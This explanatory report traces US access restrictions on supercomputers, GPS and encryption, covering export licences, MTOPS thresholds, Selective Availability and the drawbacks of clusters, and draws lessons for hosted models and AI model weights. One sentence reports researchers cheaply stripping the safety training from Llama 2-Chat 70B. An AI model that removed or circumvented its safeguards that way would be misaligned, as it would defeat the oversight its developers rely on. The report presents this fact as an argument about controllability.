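# How states and firms restricted access to GPS, satellite images, supercomputers and encryption, and what this suggests about AI models

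## Dual-use technology and the ways of restricting it

A dual-use technology has both civil and military uses. The Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of American navigation satellites, can guide a delivery van or a missile. A supercomputer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. Farmers use satellite images to check their crops, and generals use them to locate enemy troops. Encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, protects bank transfers and military orders. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people fix those flaws or exploit them.

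The United States has restricted access to GPS, satellite images, supercomputers and encryption, but it has rarely kept them from the public altogether. More often, it let civilians and foreign buyers have the technology in a worse version than the American military had, or on terms it could change. In this report, "access restriction" means any measure by a state or firm that limits who may use a technology or how well it works for them.

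The label "dual-use" excludes little, because almost any technology has some military use; armies need trucks and boots. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications, and the regulations also cover some purely civilian items. The harder question is which items make enough of a difference to be worth controlling.

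### Selling widely or keeping the lead

When a country leads in one of these technologies, selling it widely brings in money, some of which funds the next generation, and gives foreign customers less reason to develop their own. It also lets adversaries obtain the technology. Restricting sales delays this but leaves the foreign market to anyone else who can supply it.

Merten (2025), in *The Commercial-National Security Dilemma*, describes a conflict between firms and the government over dual-use technology. Firms have to compete with foreign rivals that may not face the same restrictions, while the government wants to use the technology itself and deny it to adversaries. The scholars Merten reviews agree that US officials have leaned towards security in most dual-use industries.

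Security and sales do not always conflict, however. Todd Harrison and Matthew Strohmeyer, whom Merten cites on satellite imaging, point out that a commercial lead gives the US government regulatory control over the most advanced systems. Washington can set conditions for an American satellite company that it cannot set for a French one. Merten goes further and treats the problem as a positive-sum game, in which good policy advances both interests. That seems plausible for satellite images, since the government can buy them from a company and continue to regulate it. It is less convincing for a computer that a foreign weapons laboratory buys once and keeps.

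Congress has not settled how to balance security and trade in export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on dual-use exports, lists among its aims both preserving American military superiority and keeping Americans competitive in global markets. Under the act, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), officials may use their powers only to further all the listed objectives, but the act does not rank those objectives for cases where they conflict. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the balance as a decades-old challenge.

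A government's options for restricting a technology depend partly on how many others can make it. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes an approach it calls unilateral access denial, in which the United States tries to maintain a technological monopoly. This can work only while the monopoly lasts. Once other countries can supply the technology, the United States has to either agree with them on what to withhold or negotiate rules that buyers accept too.

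### Five ways of restricting access

A government or a firm that wants to restrict a technology has roughly five ways of doing it.

- Refusing a licence. The government blocks a particular sale, as Washington did with supercomputers for buyers it did not trust.
- Selling a weaker version. In the 1990s American firms sold foreign customers software with shorter encryption keys than customers at home could have, which made the messages easier to crack.
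- Degrading a service at its source. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the United States added a deliberate error to civilian GPS signals until May 2000.
- Interrupting a service. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic, under a US government order to shut foreign nationals out of two models, disabled them for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
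- Buying up the supply. In 2001 the US government paid a satellite company for exclusive rights to its images of Afghanistan, so that nobody else could have them.

| Restriction | Who decides | Speed of reversal | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a licence | The government | Quick on paper, but the buyer may have gone elsewhere | None over goods already shipped, apart from inspections |
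| Selling a weaker version | The government sets the limit and the firm builds to it | Slow: customers have to replace what they bought | None over copies already sold |
| Degrading a service | The operator, which may be the state itself | As fast as the operator can send a command | Full control of the signal |
| Interrupting a service | The operator, or a government that can give it orders | Hours to weeks | Full control of future use, none over what users have already received |
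| Buying up the supply | Whoever can pay, if the seller agrees | When the contract ends | Depends on the contract |

Control after delivery makes the biggest difference. Nobody can recall a computer once it has reached its buyer. Congress did require checks on supercomputers after export, but *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that many critics thought these checks ineffective. Even a perfect inspection would only reveal misuse, and the buyer would still have the machine. So officials have to get the decision right before the sale, by guessing what the buyer will do.

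The operator of a satellite signal or an AI service can tolerate a mistake about access for a while, because it can quickly change what users get. The government lifted its order on Anthropic's models after 18 days, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). But users also know that access can change quickly, so a foreign air force or hospital that depends on a service has to consider what happens if someone turns it off. The easier that is, the stronger the case for paying for an alternative.

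Some technologies are partly a product that the buyer keeps and partly a service that the provider can still restrict. GPS receivers were shipped to buyers, but the United States still controlled the signal they picked up. A satellite company can refuse to supply new images, but the customer keeps the ones already delivered.

Buying up the supply differs from the other methods because it requires no legal power, only money and a willing seller. The buyer also pays the seller, whereas a firm that loses a sale because a government refuses a licence usually bears the loss.

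### Licences, thresholds and foreign substitutes

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign buyer. Many licence requirements come from a public list of items, but the Commerce Department can also impose one by writing privately to a company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

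BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include both sending an item out of the country and giving a foreign national inside the United States controlled technology or source code, which is called a deemed export. *§ 734.15 Release* covers showing someone the material or discussing it with them. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled source code in California, this legally counts as an export to India, and the employer may need a licence first.

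The deemed export rule does not cover American citizens or permanent residents, as BIS explains in *Deemed exports*. It also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer can run but people cannot easily read, because the concern is with someone learning how to make the product.

A control threshold is the performance level above which an item needs a licence. Until 2006 the United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters can look up a numerical threshold in advance, and officials do not have to judge each machine. But the threshold stays fixed until officials change it, while computers keep getting faster. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Between 1998 and 2004 the executive branch raised the threshold several times, and members of Congress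 complained that it did so without clearly explaining what each increase meant for national security.

An item has foreign availability if a buyer refused by one country can get a comparable item from another. When the United States restricts such an item, the American seller may lose a sale while the buyer is denied very little. Congress accepted this point in the 2018 Act, describing controls that one country applies alone to widely available items as generally "less effective".

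BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out a formal test for whether a controlled item is available abroad. The rival item must come from a non-American source, be of comparable quality, actually be obtainable, and exist in large enough quantities to defeat the purpose of the control. For a country on the regulation's list of "controlled countries", that means enough to meet its military needs. An exporter can submit evidence such as foreign manufacturers' catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. If the claim succeeds, the Secretary lifts the national security control or approves the licence, provided there is no foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can still overrule this on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to cut off the foreign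 supply.

As written, this gives exporters strong protection, but it does not cover the encryption products that the government moved from its munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in 1996. The version in force in June 2026 still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as controlled countries, 22 years after they joined NATO, which suggests that nobody has relied on it much recently.

### Model weights and hosted models

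Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, if those are powerful enough. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers. Customers send it requests over the internet and get answers back without receiving the weights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, in a table, several levels of access between keeping a model private and releasing its weights. Some hosts let people use a model only through a particular application, such as a chatbot. Others let customers connect their own software to the model, or train it further, without giving them the weights. Making the weights downloadable is the biggest step because the developer cannot undo it.

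Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a model's host can still do after launch: watch for abuse and investigate it, limit how much people use the model, cut off access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The host can do none of this once someone is running a downloaded copy, and that person can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. Websites that distribute weights can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can pass it on.

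Published model weights resemble a shipped computer, but they are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing. A hosted model is closer to a GPS signal, except that GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below and receive no signals back from civilian receivers, while a host sees each request and which account it came from. The host can therefore give different groups different versions or permissions, which is called tiered access. However, it can sort people only by what it knows about them, and it may well not know their nationality.

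All of this control depends on keeping the weights secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded a model's weights legally, and possibly a better model.

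### Questions for each case

A supercomputer and a satellite photograph have little in common as objects, which makes it hard to compare the restrictions on them directly. The same five questions apply to both, and to GPS, encryption and AI models:

- What advantage did the restriction protect? Years of superiority in weapons design are a different thing from a few weeks of secrecy about where troops are.
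- How long did the advantage last? This need not be as long as the restriction lasted. Officials can go on refusing licences for years after the buyers have stopped needing them.
- Who bore the cost? It may have been the adversary, but it may equally have been exporters, allies or ordinary civilian users.
- Who found a substitute? A substitute can be worse than the original and still be good enough for the purpose that worried the government.
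- What ended the restriction? If a foreign competitor made it pointless, that counts against it. If officials dropped it because they had found a better way to protect the same advantage, it may have done its job.

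## Supercomputer export licences, from the Cold War to 2006

Western governments founded the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in 1949 to restrict sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on a common list of goods. If one member wanted to sell a listed item, the others could block the sale. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its technology turned out to be far behind the West's, which McLoughlin and Fergusson take as a sign that CoCom had worked. Central planning probably also contributed to the gap.

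Supercomputers suited case-by-case licensing. Until the 1990s only a few existed and American firms made almost all of them, so officials could look closely at each buyer. Japan was the other important maker, and in 1984 it agreed with the United States to coordinate supercomputer sales to third countries, including the non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover.

A licence could come with conditions that lasted long after the sale. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described these safeguards in *Export Controls* (1998). The seller or the buyer might have to restrict access to the computer and inspect its logs and output. The buyer might also have to accept electronic monitoring, or visits at short notice by officials or the seller's staff, who would check the programs on the machine. But Commerce Department officials told GAO that they no longer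 reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the safeguards ultimately the responsibility of the exporter, which hoped to sell the customer more computers.

The US government worried most about nuclear weapons, although a country does not need a supercomputer to build a simple one. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Fast computers matter more to a country that already has data from nuclear tests and wants smaller or more reliable weapons. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that supercomputers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned all testing. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. Officials had no information on how particular countries would use the machines for missiles and conventional weapons.

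### India's Cray and the PARAM computers

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, then one of the fastest computers in the world, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Reagan administration feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, so it refused to allow the sale of the model India wanted and approved a less powerful one for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build a supercomputer in India. In 1991 the centre finished the first of its PARAM computers, which got their speed from many ordinary processors working in parallel.

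The refusal appears to have created a rival in PARAM, but a weak one. In 1998, US Energy Department officials believed that the PARAM series ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India would not let them test it. At the top of the market, American and Japanese firms were competing to sell machines of 20,000 MTOPS and more. PARAM also ran on American microprocessors, so India still depended on the United States for the most important component, and it went on buying American computers. Nor did the refusal make American firms lose their export markets. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report on foreign suppliers, found that these firms could not name a single sale in India, China, Russia or similar countries that they had lost to a foreign vendor.

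However, PARAM could have defeated the purpose of the refusal even if it could not compete with Cray. The Energy Department thought that India, after its nuclear tests of May 1998, could make good use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in its weapons programme, and PARAM fell inside that range. This does not prove that weapons scientists used it, but it suggests that a computer with a tenth of the power of the best machines could have been good enough for weapons work.

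It is also hard to say how much the refusal contributed. CoCom had kept Western computers from Moscow for decades, yet one Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Russian computer makers lacked money and customers. So a refusal alone does not enable a country to build its own computer. It gave India a motive, but Indian engineers also needed funding and processors they could buy abroad.

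### How the United States measured a computer

From 1991 to 2006, whether a computer needed a licence depended on its "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a regulation from the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS), sets out the three-step method for calculating it.

1. Find each processor's calculating rate, *R*. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind that most scientific work uses, this is one divided by the time in microseconds that the processor takes for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. A processor that needs a thousandth of a microsecond has a rate of 1,000.
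2. Adjust for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the processor handles. The adjustment is *L* = 1/3 + (word length)/96, which is 1 for a 64-bit processor and 2/3 for a 32-bit one. Multiplying *R* by *L* gives the processor's theoretical performance, *TP*.
3. Combine the processors, starting with the fastest: *CTP* = *TP*₁ + *C*₂*TP*₂ + … + *C*ₙ*TP*ₙ. The first processor counts in full and the others at a discount, *C*, which depends on how closely they are connected.

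The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser export control group, replaced CoCom in 1996 and used the same formula. Its 1998 control list gives *C* as 0.75 for processors that share memory. In a computer with four 64-bit processors of 1,000 MTOPS each, all sharing memory, the first counts for 1,000 and each of the other three for 750, so the computer rates 3,250 MTOPS.

If processors had separate memories but were linked by fast, specially designed connections, the later ones counted for less. The 2nd to the 32nd counted for up to 0.75 of their individual ratings, the next 32 for up to 0.60, the 65th to the 256th for up to 0.45, and any beyond that for up to 0.30. A machine with 256 processors of 1,000 MTOPS would therefore rate up to 129,850 MTOPS. But under the regulation, exporters were not to add up processors joined by a local area network, the kind that links computers in an office, so 256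 single-processor computers joined that way still counted as 256 separate machines of 1,000 MTOPS.

This was reasonable when office networks were too slow for serious scientific computing. It later became the biggest hole in the system.

### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced most individual licensing with rules that depended on the destination. Officials sorted countries into four tiers based on their weapons programmes, export controls, relations with the United States and the risk that they would pass the computers on.

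| Tier | Countries | Licence rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | No licence at any speed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and Latin America | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers |
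| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

Under these rules, an American company could sell the 3,250 MTOPS computer in the example to a Chinese car maker without a licence, but it needed a licence to sell the same computer to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

The company itself had to work out which kind of buyer it had. This was hard in China, where many state-owned businesses had close ties to the army. Some officials and people in the industry told GAO that computer firms lacked the information to do this. The government sometimes had that information, but under the new rules it would often learn of a sale only after the computer had left.

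The change greatly reduced the government's workload. Commerce approved 395 licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, while recorded exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. GAO warned against attributing all of this to the new rules. The old system had not turned away large numbers of buyers. Commerce refused only one application in 1995, though exporters withdrew 63 others, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

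### Unlicensed shipments and the response from Congress

Russia had tried several times to buy American computers for nuclear-related work, and the United States had refused. After the 1996 change, Russia got IBM computers without a licence and installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 machines sent to a Russian weapons laboratory, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 at Arzamas-16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiations Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

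In a second case, in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer without a licence to an institute in Changsha that did weapons research for the Chinese army. China returned the machine that November. Governments can occasionally get a computer back through diplomacy, but by then the buyer may have used it for months.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president also had to justify to Congress any increase in the thresholds.

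This seems a sensible fix, because companies could still export almost as quickly as under the 1996 system, and officials could check each buyer against what the intelligence agencies knew. The same law also required inspections after delivery, which worked less well. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not what it was doing. Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that it was easy to hide a computer's real use, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, including some for machines that were by then too slow to need controls.

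GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that the government approved the export of 4,092 computers to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 to China and 503 to Russia. Some of these were processor upgrades, and exporters did not necessarily ship everything that was approved. GAO estimated that 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, might have been going to military or other sensitive users, because they had needed a licence and a civilian could have bought the same computer without one. The 141 excludes computers above 7,000 MTOPS, which needed a licence whoever the buyer was, so the total number of licensed computers was higher.

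More than half of the 141 were for India. Of the 113 computers approved for India, 79 had needed a licence, compared with 48 of the 1,924 for China. India had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which may explain some of the difference. But China also had nuclear weapons, and the Energy Department thought its programme would gain the most. Perhaps nearly all of the Chinese buyers were civilians, or perhaps officials could not tell whether they were.

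### A limit that followed the market

| Date | Level above which a licence was needed (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
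| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

In February 1994, a Bureau of Export Administration regulation raised the US limit from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The United States had wanted 2,000, which some accounts give as the limit adopted in 1993, but Japan would accept only 1,500. Even after the increase, exporters to China still needed a licence for anything above 260 MTOPS.

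The limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia rose 27-fold between January 1996 and March 2002, an average of about 72 percent a year, or a doubling every 15 months. The limit for military buyers started at 2,000 MTOPS and rose 95-fold, more than doubling each year on average. The government left the civilian limit unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in under three years.

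Officials mostly based the new limits on what Intel was about to sell. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer with a forthcoming Pentium III chip to reach 12,251 MTOPS, and the government set the limit at 12,300. A year later, an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS was due to be released, and the government raised the limit to 28,000. The 190,000 limit reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

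None of these figures was based on the computers' military value. The administration told Congress that computers at every level had military uses, and that it was raising the limits because the machines had become too common to control. The law also required the president to discuss all significant military uses of the newly released computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) points out that a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 such uses for machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report covered only 22. The president's report did not explain how any of these uses would affect American security if China or Russia adopted them.

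The August 2000 change also ended the separate, lower limit for military buyers. According to the Federal Register notice (2000), removing the distinction would let agencies concentrate on "meaningful control levels". From then on, a weapons laboratory in a tier 3 country faced the same limit on computer speed as a university, although the government kept a general power to block sales of computers of any speed to weapons programmes.

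In 2025 the United States set a fixed threshold for exports of AI model weights. If officials leave such a threshold unchanged as technology advances, they end up spending their time licensing ordinary products, but if they keep raising it, they need some other reason to stop at one number rather than the next.

### The dispute over whether anyone could control the machines

The 1996 rules relied heavily on a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments and written by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. It concluded that exports of American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control, and that exports of those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

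The Stanford team called computers "uncontrollable" if keeping track of them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. This depended on such things as a computer's size and price, how many had been sold, whether it was sold through resellers and how easily the owner could upgrade it. A manufacturer could keep track of a few room-sized machines sold directly to laboratories, but not thousands of smaller ones sold through distributors. About two years after a model came out, its first owners would start to replace it, and the maker would lose track of the old machines. Buyers could also purchase a computer below the limit and add processors later without telling anyone. The team thought that trying to control such machines would burden the industry and discredit export controls in general.

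GAO thought that the team had not shown this. The study gave no data on how many computers had gone astray and did not estimate the cost of tracking them. It was vague about when tracking might become difficult, which could be at 200 units or at several thousand. GAO asked the government for cases in which a country had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, and got none. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, but did not because the government had not systematically collected the information. The administration went ahead anyway, and officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS if everything below 4,000 was already beyond control.

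GAO's best evidence was that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and that their few serious competitors were in Japan and Germany, which had similar export controls. A Chinese laboratory that could not buy a fast computer from an American firm would therefore have had trouble finding one elsewhere.

The Commerce Department replied that this view was outdated, because it mattered little whether foreigners made such computers when American ones were on sale all over the world. GAO was asking whether China could buy the computers from a non-American supplier, and the answer was mostly no, while the Stanford team was asking whether the United States could stop its own computers from reaching China through resale and smuggling. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States was helping to create foreign supply by exporting computers and parts.

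On the evidence available in 1998, GAO's argument about method was stronger, because a government that declares something uncontrollable should be able to explain how it knows. GAO also showed that the administration had exaggerated. In 1999 the Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but an industry study the department had used forecast sales the following year of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines. Owners also had to go back to the manufacturer to add Pentium III processors to an eight-processor machine, which gave the manufacturer some chance of noticing the upgrade.

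But the Stanford team was right about the trend. By October 1999, single processors from Motorola and AMD exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which exporting a whole computer to a military buyer had required a licence since 1996. An eight-processor Intel machine reached nearly 9,000 MTOPS. The team's date of 1997 for 7,000 MTOPS was perhaps two years too early, at least for computers built from mass-market chips.

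### What the manufacturers wanted

Computer makers lobbied for higher limits throughout this period. Their best argument was that American military superiority now depended on a healthy commercial industry. During the Cold War, the armed forces had paid for much of the research behind new computers. By the late 1990s, they were buying many of their computers from commercial firms that funded research from sales. Those firms might fall behind if they lost customers to foreign rivals because of export rules. The administration adopted much of this argument, and when Congress asked how the computers newly released from controls might affect national security, the president's 1999 report discussed the importance of a strong computer industry.

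The figures give this argument little support for tier 3. Between January 1996 and September 1997, tier 3 countries bought about 6 percent of American exports of high-performance computers. In 2004 China took about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components, and that year's licence applications to export computer equipment, software and technology to China were worth $35 million in total, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. These numbers might have been larger without the restrictions, and companies may have cared more about China's future market than its current one. Still, it is hard to believe that the industry's research budget depended on those sales.

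The industry's complaint about paperwork was stronger. When a limit falls below the speed of an ordinary business server, exporters have to screen and report sales that nobody is worried about. If the limit for China had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS, it would have covered many of the desktop computers on sale in 2004.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem over a network. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. No single machine in such a cluster needed a licence, but the fastest clusters reached two and a half times the limit the government later set for China and Russia, in August 2000.

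Connecting computers into a cluster added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Much of the software was free on the internet, and universities around the world taught parallel programming. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at an Indian research centre and reported that another Indian facility was advertising its cluster design while on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert technology to weapons programmes. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that buyers in China were clustering less powerful American computers to get more speed.

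Clusters had disadvantages. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that building a cluster was easier than running one. Without a manufacturer's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. This extra work would matter less in India or China, where skilled labour was cheap. The more lasting problem was that some calculations cannot be split among computers working at the same time, and others, such as those in a battle, need an answer sooner than a cluster can give it. A country still needed a traditional supercomputer for these, so refusing to sell one could do some good.

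Still, GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, much as the Stanford team had expected five years earlier. GAO thought the government still needed to find out what other countries were doing with their computers. It also collected twelve ideas for improving the system, including counting processors instead of operations, fitting exported machines with monitoring devices and restricting network equipment. Most would have done nothing about clusters. Restricting network equipment would have helped control them, but manufacturers around the world already sold it cheaply.

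In January 2001 President Clinton said that he favoured ending the computer controls, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that part of the law. The administration could still raise the control levels, and in December 2003 the Bush administration raised the general level from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Computers below the new level no longer needed a licence except for embargoed and sanctioned countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced.

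### The change to adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States stopped using MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the main reason was that the old formula rated cheap computers made from standard chips as equal to specialised supercomputers. It counted simple operations on short numbers, which standard chips could by then do very quickly for video and graphics. Counting these operations could overstate the chips' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

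The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate, *R*, by a weight, *W*, and adds up the results: *APP* = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which perform the same operation on a long list of numbers at once and were the main processors in traditional supercomputers. It is 0.3 for all others, because they usually achieved a much smaller share of their theoretical speed on real problems. The government set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops.

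Worked examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) show that a computer's design greatly affected how many processors it could have without a licence. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, rates about 0.0163, so 47 of them exceed the limit. An ordinary AMD Opteron processor rates 0.00156, so one machine with a specially designed network could contain 480 of them before the buyer needed a licence.

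The new formula kept the old exception for ordinary networks. A cluster of Opteron servers joined by Ethernet, the standard office network, has the rating of a single server, 0.00624, however many servers it contains. This time officials made the exception knowingly, having considered the Chinese clusters already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers and chosen a limit that left such systems uncontrolled. They also considered which computers the government could still control, mainly vector machines and others with proprietary networks. A committee of industry and government representatives had developed the formula. The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously.

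The 2006 rule thus still required licences for computers that a buyer could not easily assemble from parts. A civilian customer in Shanghai could link a thousand four-processor Opteron servers over Ethernet without a licence. A Cray XT3 with about the same number of equally fast processors, joined by Cray's own network, rated 6.39 weighted teraflops, more than eight times the limit.

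## Degraded civilian GPS in use, 1990 to 1996

Unlike an exported supercomputer, the GPS signal stayed under the control of the US Air Force, which ran the satellites. From March 1990 the Air Force made GPS less accurate for everyone except the American military, its allies and a few other authorised users. Civilian receivers still worked, but the positions they gave could be wrong by 100 metres.

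### From travel times to a position

The full system has 24 satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and its position. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research institute RAND for the White House, explains how a receiver uses these broadcasts.

1. Each satellite sends out a known sequence of ones and zeros, called a code. The receiver generates the same code itself.
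2. The receiver shifts its own copy in time until it lines up with the one arriving from the satellite. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time.
3. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, to get the distance. A signal that took 0.07 seconds came from 21,000 kilometres away.
4. The receiver does this for several satellites and finds the one place that fits all the distances.

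Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a thousandth of a second would make every distance wrong by 300 kilometres. Fortunately, this error is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown and use a fourth satellite to find it. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

*ρ*ᵢ = √[(*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²] + *cb*

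where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) is the satellite's, *b* is the error of the receiver's clock and *c* is the speed of light. Four satellites give four equations, which is enough to solve for *x*, *y*, *z* and *b*.

This does not help with errors in the satellites' clocks. If one satellite's clock is wrong by 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the measured distance to that satellite is wrong by about 30 metres, and an ordinary receiver cannot correct the error.

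### Why the Pentagon degraded the open signal

The satellites broadcast two codes. The coarse acquisition (C/A) code, for civilians, has 1,023 bits and repeats every thousandth of a second, so any receiver can quickly find its place in the sequence. The precision code, for the military, is about 6 trillion bits long and takes a week to repeat. It is more accurate and harder to jam, but its length makes it hard for a receiver to find its place. Military receivers therefore usually locked on to the civilian code first and then switched. In January 1994 the Pentagon officially began encrypting the precision code, which kept out unauthorised users and made it very hard for an enemy to fool American receivers with fake signals.

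The Pentagon built GPS for military purposes but expected civilians to use it too. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, President Reagan promised that civilians everywhere could use GPS once it was ready.

The designers had expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military one to about 10, which would have given American forces a large advantage without any deliberate degradation. But when engineers tested the system in the 1970s, the civilian code was accurate to 20 or 30 metres. Adversaries would therefore get, for free, much of the accuracy the United States had developed for its own weapons.

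According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), which Congress had requested, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of only 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon settled on 500 metres, then changed this in June 1983 to 100 metres, the accuracy the designers had originally expected. It switched on Selective Availability, the feature that degraded the civilian signal, on 25 March 1990.

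### How large the error was

Selective Availability had two parts. The first, dither, varied the time kept by the satellites' clocks. The second, epsilon, falsified the broadcast orbit data, so that receivers had the wrong position for each satellite. Only military receivers had the keys to remove both errors. Civilian users could not quickly average the errors away, even when standing still, because parts of them changed slowly. The clock errors also had to differ between satellites, because a receiver would have treated an error common to all of them as a fault in its own clock and removed it.

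The error in a position depends on the errors in the distances and on where the satellites are. Satellites spread widely across the sky give a better position than satellites close together, and engineers express this as a geometry factor. For horizontal positions, the usual formula is

95% error ≈ 2 × geometry factor × typical range error

where the range error is the error in the distance to one satellite, and about 95 percent of positions fall within the resulting radius. A range error of 33 metres and a geometry factor of 1.5 give 99 metres. The National Research Council assumed a smaller range error and a less favourable geometry factor of 2, and got almost the same result.

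| Source of error | With Selective Availability (metres) | Without it (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 |
| Delay in the upper atmosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Delay in the lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
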